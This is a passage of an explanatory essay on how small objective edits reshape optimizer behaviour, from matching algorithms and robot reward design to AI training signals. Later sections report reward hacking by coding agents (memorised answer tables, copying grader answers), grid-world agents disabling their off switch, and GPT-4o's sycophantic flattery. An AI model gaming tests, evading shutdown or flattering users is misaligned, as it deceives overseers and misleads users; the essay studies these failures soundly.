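1. Choose a ratio α slightly above 2, and draw a random number *s* between 1 and α. The thresholds are *s*, *s*α, *s*α² and so on, continuing downwards in the same way.
2. Sort the edges into bands between these thresholds, and put them all in a random order.
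3. Start with the heaviest band and work down. Within each band, go through the edges in the random order and accept each one whose two ends are both still free.

The algorithm ignores differences within a band, so a bonus matters only if it moves an edge's weight past a threshold. If the thresholds were fixed, even a tiny bonus could move a weight that was just below one past it. Randomizing the thresholds with *s* makes the chance of crossing proportional to the bonus. When α is 2.1, raising a weight from 10 to 10.2 has about a 2 percent chance of crossing a threshold.

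The random order keeps most chains of displacement short. An edge can be displaced only by a neighbour that comes earlier, so a change can travel along six edges in a row within a band only if those six are in one particular order, which has a 1 in 720 chance. According to *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms* (2019), when all edges weigh the same, this random greedy method always finds at least half the maximum number of pairs. Deleting one edge changes at most one pairing on average.

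### What stability costs

With several bands, Kumabe and Yoshida's algorithm guarantees at least 1/(4α) of the best total weight, which is just under one eighth. This guarantee covers the worst possible problem, and typical results can be much better. In the ring of five, the algorithm serves about 4.3 drivers on average and never fewer than four, because another pair can always be added to a plan with fewer than four.

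That is still a large loss, since the exact program serves everyone. In a ring of a thousand drivers, the random greedy method leaves about 135 without a rider on average, whereas the rearrangement it prevents would have lost 0.001 percent of the total.

The stable algorithm also leaves R4, the wheelchair user, worse off. With the exact program, a bonus of 0.2 guarantees R4 the car with the ramp. With the stable algorithm, the same bonus raises R4's chance of getting that car only from about 43 percent to about 44 percent, because the algorithm barely responds to small weights, including those that people chose deliberately.

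In return, the company gets a limit on disruption that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The proof gives a constant of 12α³/(α − 2), which is about 1,100 when α is 2.1. Its lowest value is 324, when α is 3 and the guaranteed share of the best total has dropped to one twelfth. At that setting, a bonus of 0.2 can change the output by at most about 65 on average. This limit is of little use for five drivers, whose pairings can change by only about 100 in total. It is strong for a thousand drivers, because the exact program would have replaced pairings worth 10,000 with others worth about the same.

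One step in the proof of this constant needs checking. Kumabe and Yoshida omit it because Yoshida and Zhou had published a similar argument in 2020. *Low-Sensitivity Matching via Sampling from Gibbs Distributions* (Yoshida and Zhang, 2025) has since reported a flaw in the 2020 paper's analysis of how the random greedy method responds when a participant leaves. It is unclear whether the flaw affects the omitted step. The guarantee of nearly one eighth of the optimum doesn't depend on that step.

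Yoshida and Zhou describe an algorithm that picks one of two completely different matchings, each with probability one half, both before and after an edit. It counts as stable because its probabilities have hardly changed, but running it again after the edit could still reassign everyone. To avoid this, a company has to draw the random numbers once and reuse them. That is unfair to people whose pairings come late in the random order, because they will lose out every day. Drawing a new order each morning would share out the bad luck, but it would also reassign many people.

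### How close to the best plan can a stable algorithm get?

The rearrangement can't always be kept small if an algorithm must always find a maximum matching. Removing one edge from a ring of possible pairings sometimes forces such an algorithm to rearrange the whole ring, and Yoshida and Zhang note that a line of possible pairings causes the same problem.

Yoshida and Zhou also used the ring to calculate how much a near-maximum algorithm must change its matching when one edge is deleted. An algorithm that is almost always near the maximum must usually return one of the two maximum matchings of an even-numbered ring. If an edge is deleted from the likelier one, the algorithm must then usually return the other. Their calculation implies that an algorithm that loses at most 1 percent of the pairs on average must, on some problem, change at least 4 pairings on average when one edge is deleted.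 If it loses at most 0.1 percent, it must change at least 42.

Newer algorithms recover much of the value that the one-eighth guarantee gives up. Those in *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms via Proximal Gradient Trajectory Analysis* (Liu, Velegkas and colleagues, 2024) guarantee nearly half of the best total when matching two separate groups, such as drivers and riders, and nearly a quarter in general. Liu and colleagues also count how many pairings change rather than measuring their total weight, which is closer to what reassigned people care about. Their limit on the number of changed pairings applies only to sufficiently small changes in the weights, and it grows with the square root of the number of possible pairings.

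Their method first allows fractional matches and subtracts a penalty for putting everything on one option. Suppose L can swap with K or M, each swap is worth 1, and the penalty is half the sum of the squares of the two fractions. Without a bonus, L is split evenly between K and M. A bonus of 0.1 for M moves the split to 45 percent for K and 55 percent for M, and L is matched entirely with M only when the bonus reaches 1. A rounding step then turns the fractions into a real matching and preserves most of this stability.

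*Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (Gima, Kumabe and Yoshida, 2025) gives an algorithm for cases where the possible pairings form a tree-like network. The algorithm can get as close to the best total as the user likes, while its Lipschitz constant grows only with powers of the logarithm of the network's size. It builds a solution from smaller pieces. Where an exact method would keep the better of two partial solutions, it chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*c* × weight) for some constant *c*.

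Applying that rule directly to the two plans for the ring, with *c* at 10, gives "all shift" a 27 percent chance without the bonus and a 73 percent chance with it. With a larger *c*, the rule picks the better plan more reliably, but the probabilities change more abruptly. Rings count as tree-like for this purpose, but a dense kidney pool does not. Gima and colleagues prove that on general networks, some of the problems their method covers can't have both near-optimal solutions and such a small constant.

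Yoshida and Zhang's own algorithm suits networks where nobody has many options. It draws a matching at random, and each additional pair multiplies a matching's chance of being drawn by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100 and equal weights, it would serve all five drivers in the ring about 89 percent of the time and four of them nearly all the rest of the time. The limit on changed pairings doesn't depend on the number of participants, but halving the permitted loss roughly squares the limit. The result applies when a possible pairing is deleted, as when a driver's ramp breaks, but not when its weight changes, as with a new bonus for ramps.

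These theorems all concern worst cases. A kidney exchange or a ride-hailing company would want to compare such an algorithm with an exact one on its own records, counting the people served and the people reassigned.

### Limits inside the problem

A company can also keep its exact optimizer and add a limit to the problem, most simply a cap on lost value. The program runs once to find the best original total, then runs again to do as much as possible for the favoured group while keeping, for example, at least 99 percent of that total. The price of fairness then can't exceed 1 percent. The tie-breaking method of Freedman and colleagues uses a cap of zero, and the hybrid rule for sensitized patients achieves a similar limit through its scoring formula.

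A cap on lost value does little to limit reassignment. In the ring of five, "all shift" loses just under 0.2 percent of the value, so a cap of 0.2 percent allows it. With a thousand drivers, it loses 0.001 percent, and almost any cap a company might choose would allow it.

The program can limit reassignment only if it counts it, for example by subtracting a penalty κ for each driver who gets a different rider. With the bonus on D3–R4, "All shift" beats the current plan by 0.1 and moves five drivers, so any penalty above 0.1/5 = 0.02 blocks it. If the same gain required moving a thousand drivers, a penalty just above 0.0001 would be enough.

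A penalty can also lead the program to make a smaller rearrangement instead of blocking the change. Suppose D4 can reach R3 and that pairing is worth 9.85, so D3 and D4 can swap riders.

| Plan | Drivers moved | Score with the bonus | Score after a charge of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | 0 | 50.10 | 50.10 |
| D3 and D4 trade | 2 | 50.15 | 50.11 |
| All shift | 5 | 50.20 | 50.10 |

The program moves all five drivers without the charge but only two with it, and R4 gets the ramp either way. Moving only two drivers lowers the original objective by 0.15, compared with 0.1 when all five move.

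In a matching problem, the charge makes the program no harder to solve, because it amounts to adding κ to the weight of every current pairing. It also provides what the earlier loss bounds lacked, a limit on the number of people who move. Let *u* be the original total and *f* the total bonus in a plan. If the new plan *M*_f replaces the old best plan *M*\* and moves *k* drivers, then

*u*(*M*_f) + *f*(*M*_f) − κ*k* ≥ *u*(*M*\*) + *f*(*M*\*).

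Since *M*\* was the best plan under the original weights, *u*(*M*_f) can't be greater than *u*(*M*\*). Therefore

*k* ≤ (*f*(*M*_f) − *f*(*M*\*)) / κ.

The number of drivers moved can't exceed the extra bonus collected divided by the charge. With a bonus of 0.2 on one pairing and a charge of 0.05, at most four drivers move, however many the city has. If the solver stops within *e* of the best score, the limit becomes the extra bonus plus *e*, divided by the charge.

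Even if the penalty for changing the current plan is too small to outweigh any real difference in value, it makes the program choose the closest of the equally good plans. This removes much of the solver noise without worsening the objective. In the example with three schools, such a penalty was enough to select the timetable with only two hours of change.

These limits assume that only the weights have changed. In practice, people also arrive and leave, and the program has to repair its plan. Yoshida and Zhou describe one version of this problem, online matching with replacements, where the aim is to keep a good matching as participants arrive while changing as few existing pairs as possible. They cite an algorithm by Bernstein, Holm and Rotenberg for matching two groups, one of which arrives over time. It always keeps a maximum matching, and its total number of replacements over *n* arrivals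 grows no faster than *n*(log *n*)². A single arrival may still cause a long chain of replacements, but the bound on the total means that few arrivals can.

### Protecting an unfair plan

The main objection to limiting change is that it protects whatever plan is already in place. Under the Boston timetable that the district tried and failed to replace in 2017, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to have the later starts. A penalty for every school moved would have made those advantages harder to remove, without anyone having to argue that they were deserved. In the ring example, the penalty that keeps five drivers with their current riders also leaves R4 without a ramp. If the current plan was chosen arbitrarily from several that tied, a penalty also preserves the advantages that some people got by chance.

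Exempting the favoured group from the charge may achieve very little. If D3 can move without a charge, "all shift" still moves four other drivers, so the charge needed to block it rises only from 0.02 to 0.025. In a long chain, nearly all the charges come from people outside the group.

A charge still allows a change when the gain is large enough. With a charge of 0.05 per driver moved, the bonus on D3–R4 has to exceed 0.35 to move all five drivers, 0.25 to cover the moves and 0.1 to cover the lost value. A company that believes R4's ramp is worth that much can set the bonus accordingly, so that it chooses to move five drivers instead of finding out afterwards that it did. This works only if somebody revisits the bonus when the charge is introduced, because adding a charge and keeping the old bonus quietly weakens the priority.

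The penalty for moving a school to a different time can also reflect how the move affects people. A flat penalty per school treats a ten-minute change and a two-hour change the same. A district could instead make the penalty proportional to the length of the change, raise it where parents have inflexible jobs, and reduce or remove it when a school loses a time slot that benefited it while disadvantaging others. The district would again face the difficulty of choosing weights, but it would account for disruption and unfairness in the same calculation.

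Spreading changes over time can also soften the conflict. A yearly limit on each school's move, like the one Michelle Wu proposed for Boston, still allows large changes eventually, provided there are workable plans along the way. In the ring, a company that allowed only two drivers to move each day would never get from "all stay" to "all shift", because every plan in between leaves someone without a ride. A charge that shrinks over time allows the full shift. If it starts at 0.05 and halves each month, all five drivers move in the third month, so they get notice but not permanent protection.

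The weight given to the current plan should also depend on whether anyone has relied on it. Families in Boston had arranged jobs and childcare around the old start times. But a kidney patient whom the program would have matched under different weights has usually received no offer and made no plans. Penalizing that patient's "reassignment" would protect a match that existed only in a comparison between two runs. The penalty makes sense once the hospital has called the patient and booked the operating room.

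## Does the same thing happen in planners that choose sequences of actions?

A small weight can rearrange a planner's whole course of action for the same reason that it can rearrange a matching. A planner, such as the software that steers a delivery robot, makes its choices in sequence, and each choice changes the options that come next, whereas a matching program makes all its choices at once. A planner can also collect the same small reward hundreds of times, so some small edits have a far larger effect than they would in a kidney exchange.

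### A robot with medicine to deliver

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. A reward *t* steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

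Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine down a corridor. At each step it can deliver the medicine, which gives a reward of 8 and ends the task, or wait in an alcove, which gives no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, delivering now is worth 8 and delivering one step later is worth 7.92, so the robot delivers at once.

To see the link with matching, take any policy and count how often it takes each action in each state, with a visit at step *t* counting as γ^t of a visit. Call this count μ(*s*, *a*). Grouping the rewards by state and action gives

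value of the policy = Σ μ(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*).

The rewards correspond to edge weights, and the counts correspond to the chosen edges. The robot can act only in states it has reached, so the counts must satisfy a set of linear equations. The earlier results on breakpoints therefore apply here too. As the weight on one kind of reward rises, the best value changes continuously, the best policy switches at breakpoints, and the discounted total of the favoured reward never falls.

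That last guarantee failed for the driver who served fewer hospital patients over a day because of a bonus for serving them. The guarantee holds again for the expected discounted total if the planner uses the correct probability of each call and optimizes the whole day as one problem.

According to Xu (2025) in *The Policy Cliff*, if no reward changes by more than δ, the best achievable value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best policy can still change abruptly, typically where two actions are equally good. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which the reward is a number *c* times the agent's position on a line. The agent should go right if *c* is positive and left if it is negative. Changing *c* from 5 to 4 therefore doesn't affect the best policy, but changing it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses every move.

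Xu also proves that entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for being random, makes the policy change gradually with the reward. But the planner then sometimes takes a worse action by design, much as the randomized matching algorithms gave up some value for stability.

### Collecting a bonus again and again

Now suppose the hospital wants the robot to give way to people, so it adds a reward of 0.1 for each step the robot spends in the alcove. Waiting forever is worth

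0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,

which beats the 8 for delivering. The robot never delivers the medicine. The bonus is about 1 percent of the delivery reward, and it has wiped out the whole of the original objective.

Waiting for a while and then delivering, say after ten steps, is never the best plan. Waiting *n* steps before delivering is worth 10 − 2 × 0.99^n, which rises with *n*. The breakpoint is a bonus of 0.08, so the robot delivers at once at 0.079 and waits forever at 0.081.

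The breakpoint depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of 0.1 per step forever | Bonus per step above which the robot never delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.008 |

Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't necessarily help. A planner that looks only two steps ahead calculates that waiting once and then delivering is worth 0.1 + 7.92 = 8.02, so the robot waits. The calculation gives the same result at every later step, so the robot never delivers.

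In a matching, a plan uses each edge at most once, so a bonus of 0.1 on one edge can cost the original objective at most 0.1. In this problem the discounted count for waiting can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the same bonus can cost up to 10. The bound of *b*/(1 + *b*) for a multiplier of 1 + *b* still holds if all rewards are nonnegative, however often the planner collects them. (In the hospital, a multiplier would have done nothing at all, because waiting originally paid zero.)

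Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm made this mistake when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In their 1998 account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on reward design, the program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In a similar example from Brown University teaching slides (2024), a robot footballer is rewarded for getting the ball, as a step towards scoring, but these rewards can add up to more than the reward for goals.

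The hospital can avoid this problem by giving the 0.1 reward only for the first step in the alcove. The robot then earns the most, 8.02 in total, by waiting one step and delivering the medicine, which is roughly what the hospital wanted.

### Reward edits that never change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe whatever the problem. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then, whenever the planner moves from state *s* to state *s*′, add

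*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

These additions cancel along any path. With discounting, the first two moves add γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) and γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), so the Φ(*s*₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

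Suppose the hospital gives the alcove a potential of 10 and everything else zero. Entering the alcove then adds 9.9 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.1, and leaving to deliver subtracts 10.

| Plan | Original value | Value with the added rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one step, then deliver | 7.92 | 9.9 + 0.99 × (8 − 10) = 7.92 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 9.9 − 9.9 = 0 |

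The robot loses whatever reward it gained for going in when it comes back out. Klassen's slides show the same fix for a toy version of the bicycle problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes a step forward and a step back total 1, so going back and forth forever yields more reward than reaching the goal. A matching penalty of 3 for each step away returns that total to −2, its value before the bonus.

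*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves, conversely, that any other transformation except a positive linear rescaling of the rewards can produce a worse policy unless one assumes more about the problem. Such a transformation may still be harmless in a particular problem, as a bonus of 0.05 per step would be for the hospital robot.

These extra rewards, known as potential-based shaping, are meant to help a program learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner given these rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates of each action's value. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the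 size of the added rewards.

The guarantee is also a drawback for anyone who wants to add an ethical priority, because an edit that can never change the best policy can't make the robot give way to anybody. A hospital that wants different behaviour has to accept some risk that the behaviour will change more than it intended.

### Values the objective leaves out

A value left out of the objective has a weight of zero, so a planner will give it up for any gain in a value that is counted, however small. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a world with several attributes that people care about and an objective that counts only some of them. If the objective strictly increases with each counted attribute and the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could still trade a little of it for more of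 a counted one. The paper also proves that true utility ends below any chosen level if the minimum is low enough.

Suppose the hospital robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and quietness, and people's satisfaction is √speed + √quietness. The robot's objective includes only speed. It starts with 2 units on each and 6 unused.

| Effort on speed | Effort on quietness | Satisfaction |
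|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Optimization helps at first, while there is spare effort to use, and then does harm as it reduces quietness. An even split would have given 4.47.

A small weight can help a lot here. If the objective were √speed + 0.1√quiet, the robot would put only about 0.1 units into quietness, yet satisfaction would rise from 3.16 to 3.46, recovering nearly a quarter of the loss. This happens because the first bit of quiet adds the most satisfaction. With a plain sum, speed + 0.1 × quiet, the small weight would change nothing, since moving a unit from speed to quietness would still lower the score.

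The theorem depends on the robot being able to gain speed by giving up quietness. If it could be quiet without going any slower, nothing would push quietness to its minimum.

### Does a more capable planner cause larger side effects?

A stronger search finds plans that a weaker one would miss. In the original ring of five drivers, an exact optimizer finds the "all shift" plan, so the bonus for the car with the ramp changes every driver's pairing. A program that tried changing only one or two pairings at a time would never reach that plan, and the bonus would have no effect.

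But a stronger search also finds ways to satisfy an edit while giving up less value elsewhere. Suppose the hospital adds 0.2 to the value of any robot route that avoids the main corridor. Before this bonus, the corridor route is worth 8, a route through a ward of sleeping patients is worth 7.9, and a service tunnel is worth 7.95. A planner that hasn't found the tunnel sends the robot through the ward, since 8.1 is more than 8. A better planner uses the tunnel, which is worth 8.15 with the bonus and doesn't disturb the patients.

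If we swap the two values, the tunnel is worth 7.9 and the ward 7.95. A weaker planner that knows about the tunnel but hasn't discovered the ward takes the tunnel and scores 8.1. The better planner finds the ward, scores 8.15 and wakes the patients. The objective doesn't include sleep, so extra skill protects the patients only when the route that spares them also scores higher. The loss bounds don't show whether it will, because they cover only the original objective.

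Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the pessimistic argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, an agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results, as stopping early did for the robot's quietness.

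The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that optimizing an arbitrary objective would usually lead to a nearly worthless outcome, while a policy chosen in ignorance would leave the world about as good as it is now. Someone who thinks most objectives lead to tolerable outcomes can reject the conclusion. The theorem also compares an objective with everything its designers value, so it doesn't measure how much a small edit adds to the danger.

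Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic tests in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid) on nine rewards that differed from a chosen "true" reward. They then enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and checked whether the true reward fell.

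| How the reward differed from the true one | Tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals, different weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of a goal, or a goal missing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured over only part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the best-known case, the true reward was based on average commuting time, but the agents were rewarded for average speed instead. Smaller networks merged their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

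The top row is the closest to a value weight, and three of its four rewards did no harm as networks grew. That count depends on how capability is measured, because longer training eventually lowered the true reward under one of the three, an Atari reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The choice of true reward also matters. In the insulin case, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the patient's true aim to be low cost.

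Riverraid also provided a counterexample. One reward function encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability but kept each reward fixed, so their results don't show how the effect of editing a reward grows with the size of the edit. They also tried to predict problems by measuring how much an agent's actions differed from a trusted agent's. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 percent.

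Research in 2026 has mostly used language models that write code or carry out computer tasks, and has looked for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see the tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

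More searching with the same models did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One search for a C compiler first produced a genuine program of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It then produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it compared candidates only by their visible scores.

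That case is good evidence that a stronger search can reach a worse solution. The overall trend is weaker evidence that better models are more honest. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose parts didn't work together, so strong models may just be better at programming.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the objective by adding visible tests that combined features. This cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, widened it by 25 points on the compiler, and made little difference on several other tasks.

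*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could finish honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. The models took shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 percent of runs. The two most successful models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but Opus never cheated and o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of runs. Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training, but different later training, had rates of 0.6 and 13.9 percent. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, the rate rose for every model, including Opus, which went from 0 to 1.2 percent. Cheating may depend on how hard the honest route is for a model and how its developers trained it.

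Studies that compare model sizes disagree too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gamed the reward less, but the lowest rate, for a model with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward, was still 11.9 percent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the reverse in its test environment, where gaming appeared only above a certain size. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), draws no general conclusion about scale from such rates, because they also reflect differences in training, prompting and tasks. That seems right. Greater capability makes some side effects larger and others smaller, and there is no known rule for predicting which.

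### Penalties for disturbing the world

If nobody can list every value a planner might violate, another approach is to penalize change in general, as a school district might penalize every school whose schedule it changes. The district can compare a new timetable with the current one. A robot's surroundings change whether or not it acts, so its designers first have to decide what counts as no change.

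In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show how much depends on this choice, which they call the baseline. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the distance between the actual state and the baseline state.

The simplest baseline for the penalty is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take it off the belt before it reaches the customer. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the sushi on the belt.

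Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. In a second grid, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

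The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To detect delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt, the agent has to simulate what follows from each action.

The measure of distance matters as well. Suppose a room has two vases. A penalty for making the baseline unreachable is 1 if the robot breaks one vase and still 1 if it breaks both, so after the first accident it has no reason to be careful. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

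*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(reachability of *s* from the baseline − reachability of *s* now, 0).

If we ignore the robot's position, the room has four states: both vases intact, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. All four are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves two of them reachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers pick a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let *Q*_i(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could collect under the *i*th of them after taking action *a*. The penalty is

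Σ |*Q*_i(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_i(*s*, do nothing)|,

divided by a scaling factor and multiplied by a weight λ. An action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also affects goals that people care about. As few as five random reward functions were enough in the tests.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses so that it applies when an agent disables its off switch. Doing so makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

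Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five small grids. Relative reachability used the baseline in which the agent never acts, and attainable utility preservation used the stepwise baseline.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
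| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent with no penalty passes the last two tests, so a penalty can only introduce the faults they check for. A version of attainable utility preservation with the starting state as its baseline stopped the pallet. Turner and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to its baseline and its use of absolute change, and they expect that relative reachability with the same two choices would also pass all five tests. In the grids of Krakovna and colleagues, both measures did well with the stepwise baseline.

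These successes come from grid worlds a few squares wide. The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its surroundings, and a version that learned without one interfered with its off switch. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is impractical in anything larger than such grids. They also chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which nobody can measure so easily in practice.

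If the penalty's weight, λ, is too low, the side effects return. In tests by Turner and colleagues, the agent never finishes its task if λ is above 1, because the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward of 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents and adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones.

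Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Compared with that, spilling coffee over the seats would not count as making things worse. Penalizing every change in ability also discourages improvements that people want.

Such a penalty also would not get the medicine out of the alcove. Waiting is the same as doing nothing, so it is not penalized. Delivering the medicine ends the task, after which the robot can't pursue any other goal, and attainable utility preservation treats that loss as a very large side effect.

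## What happened when the training signals of large AI systems were edited?

The hospital robot's designers could compute the best plan from the rewards they wrote down, but companies that build chatbots can't compute what a trained model will do from theirs. These companies start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then adjust its billions of internal numbers using two kinds of training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can edit the examples, the scores or the weights on the scores.

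The best-known early case of such an edit going wrong involved no chatbot, only a weighted sum that ranked posts for billions of people.

### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interactions between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the points system behind the change. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. These points were then multiplied by a factor that depended on how the people knew each other. According to KVIA, an American local broadcaster, Facebook had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful.

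With these point values, a holiday photo with 200 likes scores 200, while a post with six long comments and five angry reactions scores 205.

The change achieved part of its aim. The decline in comments slowed, and one internal memo found that users trusted posts from close connections more. But many users told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse, and publishers and political parties had begun writing posts to provoke a reaction. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half to 80 percent negative because of the new formula. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

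Facebook learned this from its surveys, talks with political parties, and an email from Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, who had an interest in the matter because his site had lost traffic. None of this evidence has a control group. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. A weight of 30 also isn't a small edit, and part of the formula was older. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

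Much of the harm came from people changing what they wrote in response to Facebook's new points for ranking posts, as drivers change roads when an app penalizes one. Facebook could have reranked every post from 2017 under the new points and still missed the problem, because the worst posts hadn't been written yet.

Editing the weights could also undo some of the damage. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced a boost for civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that the reduction cut false content. Zuckerberg resisted a broader version if it would materially reduce the interactions the formula was designed to produce. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post summarizing the Washington Post's reporting, says that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, apparently with no effect on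 engagement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

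OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

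To see how that can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.4. The honest answer still scores 0.6 higher with any one change and 0.2 higher with any two, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. The two bonuses in the ring of drivers, each too small to change anything alone, worked the same way.

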